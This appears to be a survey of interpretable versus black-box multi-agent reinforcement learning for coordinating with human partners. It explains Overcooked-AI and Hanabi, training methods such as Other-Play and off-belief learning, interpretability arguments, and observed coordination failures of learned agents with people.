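# Interpretable policies and black-box multi-agent reinforcement learning for coordinating with human partners

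## Learned partners, readable policies and the games used to compare them

Human–AI coordination is the study of AI systems that share a task with a person, so that the two succeed or fail as a team. Such a system acts by a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. Most policies in this field are neural networks, large sets of numerical weights that a training program adjusts by trial and error. Reading the weights does not show why the system acts as it does, so researchers call such a policy a black box. Some researchers build AI partners whose policy a person can read, such as a small decision tree or a short program. Others keep the network and attach an explanation to it. Researchers compare these partners mostly in small cooperative games.

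The most widely used of these games is Overcooked-AI, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). A person and an AI play two cooks who share a kitchen and a score. In one of the paper's illustrations, one pot holds a finished soup and another still lacks an onion. The kitchen's layout makes the person quicker at filling pots and the AI quicker at delivering, so the person should fetch the onion and the AI should deliver the soup. But the person is standing next to the plates and seems about to pick one up. An AI built on the assumption that its partner plays optimally will keep walking towards its own plates, so both cooks go for the same soup and the other pot stays unfilled.

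The person playing in that kitchen has about a second to decide what to do and wants to know only whether the AI is coming for this soup. An outside inspector would ask how the AI behaves in kitchens and with partners that nobody has tried yet, including whether it ever gives way, what it does if the person stands still, and whether it could block the only route to the stove for the rest of the game. The player might be quite happy with an AI whose policy nobody can read, provided its behavior is easy to predict, but the inspector probably would not be.

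### Overcooked-AI and Hanabi

In Overcooked-AI the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At every step each cook moves up, down, left or right, does nothing, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. A standard game lasts 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, and later studies have mostly kept them:

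- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a different job at which it is faster, as in the scene above.
- Coordination Ring is a loop that both cooks must travel without getting in each other's way.
- Forced Coordination splits the kitchen's resources so that neither cook can serve a dish alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter, which is quicker than carrying them round it but less obvious.

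Scores from different papers are often not comparable. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, for instance, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) counted deliveries of tomato soup in games of 540 steps with simulated partners and 300 steps with people.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions. Two to five players work as a team with a deck of 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and try to build each colour in ascending order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a colour recovers a token. The team has three lives and loses one for each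 wrong play. The maximum score is 25, and a team that loses all its lives scores zero, although some earlier research counted the cards played up to that point.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to name both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, if someone tells you that one card is red and there is no other reason to mention it, you play it. This is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both players use it.

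### A score that belongs to two policies

Researchers usually describe such tasks as a shared-reward Markov game. It consists of a set of possible states (where the cooks stand, what the pots hold), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the odds of each next state from the current state and both players' actions, and a reward that the players receive jointly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the expected team return as

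$$S(\pi_c, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a^c_t, a^p_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the AI's policy and $\pi_p$ is the partner's. At time $t$, the state is $s_t$, the policies produce actions $a^c_t$ and $a^p_t$, and $R$ is the reward for that step. $H$ is the length of the game, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all randomness in the game. Many papers also discount later rewards.

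The formula gives no score for $\pi_c$ alone, because how well an AI cook performs depends on its partner. A policy that assumes perfect play is safe against an opponent but can be the worst possible choice with a teammate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner blunders and both get 1.

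Under partial observability, each player receives only a local observation of the state and has to act on its own history of observations and actions. The cooperative version is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of partial observability in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. In Hanabi, the rules fix what is hidden, and every player still sees every move. In a kitchen with a limited field of view, the partner can walk out of sight, and what the AI knows changes as the two move. In both cases the policy needs memory, which anyone trying to read the policy also has to follow.

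Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several policies by trial and error in a shared environment, here for a shared reward. Zero-shot coordination is the harder task of working with a partner never met in training, with no practice games first. Researchers usually measure this with the cross-play score. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average score of two mixed pairs, formed by training two pairs separately with the same algorithm and then swapping partners.

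*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on Hanabi in the ordinary way average 24.5 points with themselves, 15.6 with networks from other runs of the same training (cross-play), and 4.0 with a bot that follows written conventions used by human players. Training that kept the policies more random raised the cross-play score to 24.4, but the score with the bot rose only to 4.4. A high cross-play score therefore shows that policies trained by the same algorithm play well together, but it doesn't show whether they would play well with a person.

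### How researchers train a partner

The simplest method is self-play. One policy controls both cooks, and training reinforces the actions that raise their joint score over millions of steps. Two copies of the resulting policy play well together. But because the policy has trained only with itself, it hasn't learned what to do when a partner goes left where a copy would have gone right.

In population training, an agent trains with a group of other agents instead of a copy of itself. In the version Carroll and colleagues tested, pairs drawn from the group train together, and then altered copies of the best members replace the worst. Strouse and colleagues criticize this approach because agents that share a reward and all train with one another tend to end up playing the same way.

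Their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, has become the standard case and has two stages. First, 32 policies train separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they learn different habits. The researchers save each policy before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This produces novice, intermediate and expert cooks without extra training. In the second stage, they freeze all these partners and train one new policy to earn the highest average score across the whole pool, so only the new policy adapts. Including the early snapshots improved results greatly. With a simulated human as partner, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, against 4.7 when the pool held only fully trained experts. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

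Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to output the action that a person took in each situation. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between two humans on each layout, divided the recordings in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner for a reinforcement-learning policy, and the other stood in for a human at test time. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action. Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, later compared plots of such clones' play with plots of real people's play on three layouts and found that the clones did not cover the full range of what people did. Many papers still report scores with a cloned human, which are weaker evidence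 than scores with people.

A fourth approach generates new partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, which trains a network called a variational autoencoder on recorded games. One half of the network compresses a partner's whole game into a short list of numbers, a code for that partner's style. The other half takes a code and the game so far and predicts the partner's next action. Training also pushes the codes towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so one can later draw a new code at random and get a playable partner that was never in the data. The AI cook trains with many partners generated this way. Because human recordings are scarce, Liang and colleagues also train the generator on simulated players first and then adjust it with the human games they have.

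All of these methods can produce a single policy that does tolerably with everyone. Ni and colleagues show the problem in a toy signalling game, where the policy must work out which private code its partner uses for the numbers 1 to 4. As the training pool grew, a single policy fitted to the whole pool stopped adapting and played the same way with everybody. The black-box methods of 2025 and 2026 therefore infer the partner's strategy during play. Ni and colleagues sort training partners into clusters, train a policy for each, and switch to the policy whose cluster best matches the new partner. TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), uses each cluster to predict the partner's next move, shifts weight to the clusters that predicted well, and always keeps a little weight on the rest in case the person changes approach halfway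 through. In a study with 119 participants, it scored higher than both GAMMA and a single policy trained on the same pool. With simulated partners in Forced Coordination, however, the single policy beat it.

In other recent work, Yang and colleagues train a network to estimate where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next, and Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchens along with the partners. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) uses one network to choose among learned skills and another to carry out the steps, with a bonus for making the skills distinct.

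Some of these systems have parts that a person can make sense of. One network in the system of Ni and colleagues assigns probabilities to named intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and Ahmad and colleagues describe their link between skills and responses as interpretable. These parts show what the system has inferred or which mode it is in, but a network still chooses the actual moves. Some strong partners are now written as code instead. Chirra and colleagues had language models write partner policies this way, and these had the best cross-play scores on Overcooked V2, a successor to Overcooked-AI, though networks still had better cross-play scores in Hanabi.

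### Readable, explained, predictable, auditable

People use "interpretable" to mean at least four different properties of an AI partner, and they can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A policy is readable if a person can follow it in the form in which it is stored. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that there is no agreed measure of this, but most researchers accept some version of simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen the policy can work out what it will do. This can mean how hard it is to compute a single action by hand or how hard it is to read the whole policy. A single action is easy to compute in a very deep decision tree because it follows one path from top to bottom, but the whole tree is hard to read. A compact neural network might be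 easier to read in full. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code to make the comparison fair, then use computing time per action as a stand-in for the first kind of difficulty and file size for the second.

Their example of such code is a policy for a car that must climb a hill. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed and takes the action with the largest sum. Someone could reproduce this with a calculator and still not be able to explain why one of the weights is −30.830. Writing a policy as code doesn't guarantee that people can easily understand it either. Chirra and colleagues, for example, used a language model to help interpret the programs their coding agents had produced.

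Explaining a policy after training does not change it. The explanation is a separate sentence, chart or surrogate (a readable policy trained to imitate the black-box one), so it can be wrong. The basic check for a surrogate is fidelity, or how often it agrees with the black-box policy. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) sets out a broader test of whether the explanation lets someone reproduce the model's behaviour on cases they have not seen. The evaluator may have to predict the output for a given case, or see one case explained and then predict what happens when its details change. The paper warns that a language model acting as the evaluator can bypass the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence of the explanation's quality.

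Whether behaviour is predictable depends on the observer, not on how the policy is stored. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) call behaviour predictable if an observer who has seen the start can foresee the rest, legible if it reveals the robot's goal, and explicable if it matches what the observer expected. In their example, an office robot that can never move back up the floor plan takes a route that rules out collecting the mail. An observer who knows that the only other possible errand is fetching coffee can infer the goal, but one who thinks the robot might also empty the bins, or might be broken, cannot. Similarly, a cook could perfectly predict a network that always walks clockwise round Coordination Ring, but may get no help during play from a readable tree with hundreds of branches.

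To audit a policy is to have someone other than its developer or user examine it against requirements stated in advance, such as that the AI never stands in the only passage for more than ten steps while its partner is carrying a dish. An auditor can test a network by running it in thousands of kitchens, which may reveal violations but cannot show that none remain. With a small tree, the auditor can check every branch. Software can prove properties of both trees and networks, though Kohler and colleagues caution that the tools differ so much that their running times are a poor guide to which policy is easier to understand. Even reading the whole tree tells the auditor only about the AI's policy, $\pi_c$. Whether the passage stays clear also depends on what the partner does, so the auditor has to make assumptions about $\pi_p$ as well, and no written description of that policy exists for a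 human partner.

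## Theory: why policies trained together are hard to inspect

Nobody can tell from a policy's stored form why it acts as it does, and this can have several causes. The network may be too large to follow. The right action may depend on a long history and on facts the player cannot see. Or an action may have a meaning only for the partner that trained alongside the policy. Most of the training methods below fix one of these problems and leave the others unchanged.

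### Three sources of opacity

The obvious reason these policies are hard to inspect is the form of the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts as black boxes both functions too complicated for any human to understand and functions that a company keeps secret. Learned partners are usually the first kind. A network that plays Hanabi takes in the visible cards and past moves as a long list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights through several layers, and outputs an estimated value for each action. None of the numbers in between is labelled with a meaning such as "my partner wants me to play this card", because training rewards the score, not labelling. A small decision tree with named tests would not have this problem.

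Hidden information causes a different difficulty, because the same history supports different beliefs about what is hidden, depending on which policy produced it. Suppose a Hanabi partner tells you that one of your cards is green. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call this grounded information, since the card is green whatever the partner's reasons for mentioning it. But if the partner names colours only when a card is playable, you also learn that you can play it. The value of acting from a given history is therefore undefined until someone specifies the policy.

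An inspector also cannot study one hint at a time. Bard and colleagues explain that the response to a signal depends on what other situations use the same signal, and that the absence of a signal is informative too. Hanabi networks often track the past in a recurrent memory, a set of internal numbers that change after every move. These difficulties would remain even if the partner's policy were public.

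The last source is dependence on the partner. Bard and colleagues note that in two-player games of pure competition, such as chess or two-player poker, equilibria (sets of policies from which no player gains by departing alone) are interchangeable. The two players can follow policies from different equilibria and lose nothing. This is not guaranteed in cooperative games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two separately trained Hanabi networks that clashed. One hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other responded to that hint by playing its second card. Each network scored well with its own training partner, so studying either one alone would not reveal the fault, which lies in the pairing.

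### The lever game

The Other-Play paper isolates this last problem in a game that has no history or hidden cards and needs no neural network. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. The team gets 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because they can't agree on a lever beforehand, they can only choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average. If one lever is instead worth 0.9 points, strangers who choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 points every time, so two strangers who think this through should both choose it even though it is worth less.

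Self-play does not lead there. Let $p_k$ be the chance that the first player pulls lever $k$, $q_k$ the chance that the second does, and $r_k$ what the lever pays. The expected score is

$$J(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} r_k\,p_k\,q_k$$

A small increase in $p_k$ raises this score at the rate $r_k q_k$. So if the random starting point makes the second player slightly more likely to pull lever 4, training pushes the first player towards lever 4, which makes lever 4 better for the second player too. The two end up always pulling lever 4 and earning the maximum score of 1. Another random start leads to lever 7. Hu and colleagues point out that the 0.9 lever is the only one such a method would never choose, because it lowers the team's own score.

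If an agent from the lever-4 run is paired with one from the lever-7 run, they score 0 in every round, because neither policy changes after training. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so only about one pair in nine will match by chance. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random starts, the self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs.

This problem can't be detected from the training score, because every run reaches the highest score the game allows. It can't be detected from the policy alone either, even though "pull lever 4" is as readable as a policy can be. An inspector who also had the payoff table could notice that nine levers tie and ask how the agent came to prefer one of them. That question is worth asking of any cooperative policy, but it is much harder to answer in a larger game. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination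 in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. When the partner is a person, the inspector also has no written policy for the partner to compare with the agent's.

### Other-Play: training against relabelled partners

Other-Play changes the training objective so that arbitrary choices stop paying. The designer supplies a set $\Phi$ of symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the game's rules and rewards the same. Self-play maximises the score of a policy with its own partner. Other-Play maximises the average score when a random symmetry has relabelled the partner's policy:

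$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

In the lever game, a symmetry can shuffle the nine equal levers but cannot move the odd one. Suppose a policy pulls the odd lever with probability $x$. After a random shuffle, the partner pulls each of the other levers with probability $(1-x)/9$, so the objective equals $0.9x^2+(1-x)^2/9$. It is 0.11 when $x=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when $x=1$, so the best policy is now to always pull the odd lever, a policy that self-play would never choose.

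In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. During training, each player sees the game with its own random recolouring. This rules out conventions like the example in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), where hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. One player's blue may be the other's red, so giving blue a special meaning no longer helps them score.

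Hu and colleagues raised the average cross-play score of a strong self-play method from 2.52 to 15.32 by adding Other-Play. For a version that also had to predict which cards were playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. All four versions scored between 23.93 and 24.09 with their own training partners, so those scores alone didn't show how much the versions differed in cross-play. In a small test, people also scored higher with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play one.

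Some conventions survive Other-Play. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that recolouring the deck doesn't change. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses this by learning a wider set of symmetries, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They show that several policies can tie for the best Other-Play score and still be incompatible with one another. They add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as Other-Play's inventors posed it. But they also criticise the problem itself, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

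Other-Play is also a poor match for human partners. It assumes that levers and actions have no names, so its agents are designed to ignore the shared associations that names carry. People do use these associations, and behavioural game theorists have long studied how they help people settle on one option among many.

### Off-belief learning: acting as if earlier moves carried no signal

Off-belief learning goes after the circularity that produces conventions. In self-play, a hint means whatever the receiver takes it to mean, and the receiver learns to take it as the sender uses it. Any consistent code will do, so each run invents its own. Off-belief learning fixes the reading of past moves in advance. The designer names a policy $\pi_0$, and the new policy $\pi_1$ acts as if $\pi_0$ had made all earlier moves and $\pi_1$ will make all later ones. If $\pi_0$ picks moves at random, a past hint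 carries its literal content and nothing else. Formally,

$$\pi_1(a\mid\tau^i)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)/T\big)$$

where $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done so far, $Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}$ is the expected score of action $a$ under those two assumptions, and $T$ sets how much randomness remains. Hu and colleagues prove that for any $\pi_0$ and any $T$ above zero there is exactly one such $\pi_1$. The reason is easiest to see from the end of the game. At the last move there is no future to consider and $\pi_0$ fixes the beliefs, so each action has a definite value. That settles the move before it, and so on back to the start.

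A toy example has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game and gains 0.5. Self-play agents learn to use the bulb as a code. Half of the runs settle on "on means cat" and half on "on means dog", so when agents from different runs are paired, they score +10 or −10 about equally often.

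Under off-belief learning, Bob acts as if Alice had pressed the switch at random. A guess would then be worth 0 on average, so Bob would take the 0.5 instead. Using the bulb would therefore earn Alice 0.5, ending the game would earn 1, and removing the barrier would earn 10 − 5 = 5. Alice removes the barrier, and in the experiment all pairs got +5. This is half of what a pair with an agreed code could earn, but it doesn't depend on both partners having the same code.

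The method can then climb in levels. Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as its $\pi_0$, so it reads past moves as the choices of a sensible partner who shares useful facts. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Conventions come back, but each has a traceable origin in the level below. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues obtained these average scores (the last column is for play with a behaviour clone of human players):

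| Training method | With itself | Cross-play | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (an older network design) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. Of the agents discussed here, it comes closest to being a partner whose moves mean what they appear to mean. But it is still a recurrent network, and nobody can predict its next move by reading its weights.

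The uniqueness theorem also applies only to games in which players take turns, and a unique policy can still coordinate badly. When both players act at once, in a single step, off-belief learning is the same as self-play, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and would settle on an arbitrary lever. They suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the earlier one from the later player. In the lever game, the second player then treats the first as random, so each of the nine levers worth a full point has an expected value of 0.1, and the odd one 0.09. With $T$ close to zero, the second player chooses evenly among the nine, and the first player's best response is to do the same. Every run now produces the same policy, but two copies of it average 0.11 points, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play.

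In practice, separate training runs can also produce different policies. In the pet game, the higher levels began to differ between runs because some situations came up so rarely in training that noise determined what the agents did in them.

### Measuring how much a partner reads between the lines

An agent's record of play might show how far it relies on conventions if its weights don't. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) compute for each card played in Hanabi the chance that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In their worked example, the hints narrow a card to red or blue with a rank from 2 to 5. Counting out the visible cards leaves eight equally likely possibilities, three of them playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual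 one. They prove that over many games this gap goes to zero if the deck is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 off-belief agents and rose with each level to 21.7 at level 5. For pairs of people it was 26.2, though the players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its own conventions. The measure is imperfect, because a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces a positive gap, and an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero whatever its partner means to convey.

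Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, then looked for the situations in which the gap arises. People did much better than any off-belief level when a hint touched one card and they played another. Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the agents from playing cards in chosen high-gap situations. Blocking a single situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, partly because the blocked plays reappeared elsewhere. Blocking several at once lowered it by 1.84 points, while the separate losses added up to only 0.77. An auditor who tested conventions one by one would therefore underestimate how much the agent depends on them.

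### Choosing the convention with a sentence

Other-Play and off-belief learning are meant to keep policies from adopting arbitrary conventions. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) instead let a person choose the convention. In their toy game, Say-Select, Alice and Bob have five balls in front of them. Some are worth +1 and the rest −1, and only Alice can see which. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or quits. After Bob takes a ball, it goes back on the table and is now worth −1.

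Bob's whole policy fits in a small table that lists an action for each pair of numbers Alice has just said. Ordinary training without a neural network produced different tables from different random starts. Each table was optimal with the Alice that had trained alongside it, but the ones Hu and Sadigh print look like scrambled codes. Although the policy is fully visible in the table, a new partner playing Alice would not know how to coordinate with Bob without a copy of it.

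To steer the training, Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for Bob: "I should select the same number as my partner". A language model read the instruction and a description of Alice's latest move, and gave a probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$ for each of Bob's actions. Training then favoured the action with the highest value of

$$Q(\tau^i,a)+\lambda\log p_{\text{LLM}}(a)$$

where $Q$ is the learned estimate of the score and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the instruction. In ten runs out of ten, Bob took the ball Alice named and quit when Alice repeated a number. The instruction never mentions quitting; the game's reward supplied that part.

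In Hanabi, one agent was instructed to play cards whose colour its partner had hinted, and another to play cards whose rank its partner had hinted. When paired with copies of themselves, these agents scored about as well as an uninstructed one, roughly 23.8 to 24 points. Ten people then played one game with each of three agents. They averaged 18.7 points with an instructed agent whose instruction they had read, 7.8 with one whose instruction they had not read, and 9.8 with the uninstructed agent. The test was very small, but telling people one fact about the agent's convention made a large difference, even though the network remained just as hard to interpret.

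The sentence is still a claim about the agents' behaviour, not a description of their policy, and an auditor would have to test it. The language model received only the partner's last move, and Hu and Sadigh reduced the weight of its output as training went on. To find out whether the agents had followed their instructions, they had to count what the agents knew about each card when they played it.

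### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In all three methods, a network still makes the decisions. Rudin argues that people should avoid this for high-stakes decisions where they can, and that attaching an explanation doesn't help much. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may use different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

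Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they perform better than interpretable models, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin expects such cases because many different models often come close to the best achievable accuracy. If this collection of models, known as the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one, although finding it may be computationally hard.

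The point about unfaithful explanations applies more strongly to a shared kitchen than to one-off predictions. If a surrogate agrees with a network on 99% of steps, the two will differ about four times over the 400 steps of a standard Overcooked-AI game. If the disagreements are independent, fewer than 2% of games will contain none. A single different move can also change what the partner does next and lead to situations that the fidelity test never covered, so per-step agreement can overstate how well the surrogate matches the network over a whole game. But it can also understate the match, because many disagreements are harmless, such as going left and then up instead of up and then left.

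The Rashomon argument applies less well to coordination. In one-off prediction, when many models do equally well, one can pick a readable one and lose nothing. The lever game has nine best policies, all trivially readable, but the AI still has to guess which one its partner picked. Rudin is hopeful about readable models because many models can be equally good, but in this game that same variety makes partners incompatible. A readable policy would at least let the partner find out which option the AI had chosen, provided the partner has time to read it.

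Good readable models are less certain to exist for reinforcement learning than for tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, lists this as an open problem. Rewards arrive late, actions change later states, and an explanation of one action has to cover its long-term consequences. The survey notes that when a rule-based policy does slightly worse than a network, the search may have missed a good short policy, or none may exist. It knew of no general interpretable method that performed well in deep reinforcement learning. The program-writing agents of Chirra and colleagues have since performed well in at least one cooking game.

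In the position paper *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) disagree with Rudin. They argue that models designed to be readable are too rigid for large multi-agent systems, and that researchers should analyse the trained networks directly, for instance by tracing which internal components drive a decision. They concede that such methods can create illusions of understanding and that there are no true explanations to check them against. They also expect learned communication between agents to be harder to decode than ordinary language, which seems right because a code like the one in the pet game has no meaning outside the pair.

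### Lipton's objection, applied to partners

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubts that "interpretable" refers to a single property on which models could be compared. Besides simulatability, Lipton distinguishes decomposability, where each input and parameter makes intuitive sense, and algorithmic transparency, where one understands the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution. Explanations produced after the fact are a separate category. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore specify which property they mean and show that the model has it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three kinds of transparency and describes "interpretable" as ill-defined.

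Lipton set reinforcement learning aside, but the distinctions are useful for it. Off-belief learning has a form of algorithmic transparency in theory, because the theorem guarantees one solution for each starting policy, but the network that approximates that solution is neither simulatable nor decomposable. The reverse is true of Bob's scrambled table in Say-Select, where anyone can look up what Bob will do, but training could have produced many other tables. Decomposability suffers most when agents act jointly. A rule that mentions "my partner hinted blue" would pass Lipton's test because the input is easy to understand, but what the hint implies about the card depends on the partner's habits.

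Lipton also observes that people have none of these kinds of transparency. They explain themselves after the fact, perhaps inaccurately, and others work with them anyway. So a partner doesn't have to be transparent to be good to work with. This doesn't answer Rudin, who is concerned with finding errors in high-stakes systems, and an auditor can't rely on years of shared habits as a colleague can.

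Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Comparing models for a tool like COMPAS requires a test set and a measure of accuracy. Comparing cooperative policies also requires a choice of partners, which can reverse which policy scores higher. In the Hanabi tests by Hu and colleagues, Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that signals mainly by rank, while level-4 off-belief agents averaged 14.46. With a partner that signals by colour, the Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 and the off-belief agents 21.78.

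## Observed failures and the safety concerns they support

Researchers have often observed learned partners failing, but nearly always in games or simulations. Those failures directly support some safety concerns about black-box partners. Other concerns, such as people trusting these partners too much, are still supported mostly by argument.

### Unfamiliar partners

The best-supported concern is that a policy will do something useless or obstructive when its partner plays in a way that its training partners never did. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave each of them one AI partner for all five Overcooked-AI layouts. The partner had been trained by self-play, in a small population, or with a behaviour clone of human players. The last of these, the "human-aware" agent, scored higher than both others in three layouts and about level with the better of them in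 the remaining two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

More recent figures show that self-play agents can score much lower with unfamiliar partners, though these partners were AI agents from other training runs, not people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that self-play agents scored 287 with their own training partners in Coordination Ring and 41 in cross-play. The score fell from 158 to 32 in Counter Circuit, but only from 253 to 187 in Cramped Room.

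Carroll and colleagues found a smaller gap between the agents with people than with simulated humans, and they guess that this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried its soup out by the same route, and people learned to keep out of its way. The researchers excluded 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the person mainly watched the AI or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. With all the data included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). Players who test the AI this way make teamwork harder to measure, but an auditor would probably want to see their games most.

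In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would travel in one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way.

Later training methods fixed much of this. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play with several kinds of agent, and teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with self-play, population-trained or human-aware agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used the two pots about as evenly as people did, while the others strongly preferred one. One participant remarked that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In the simplest kitchen, Cramped Room, *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*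 (2023) found that four methods that train with a population all scored similarly high with people. Progress has continued since then, at least with simulated humans. With a cloned human in Cramped Room, the method in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* scored 149 and Fictitious Co-Play scored 119.

Even in Cramped Room, a small departure from normal play can make an agent fail. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes games with the agents that Carroll and colleagues released, including the human-aware one. When a person put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though the plates did not block any step needed to make soup.

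*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed example from Coordination Ring, using the publicly released human-aware agent. The person wanted to pass ingredients across the middle counter, which saves both cooks from walking round the loop. After the person put the first ingredient on the counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the rest of the game before putting an onion in the pot, and the team scored 0. When the person followed the agent's preferred strategy, in which each cook carries ingredients clockwise, the team scored 40.

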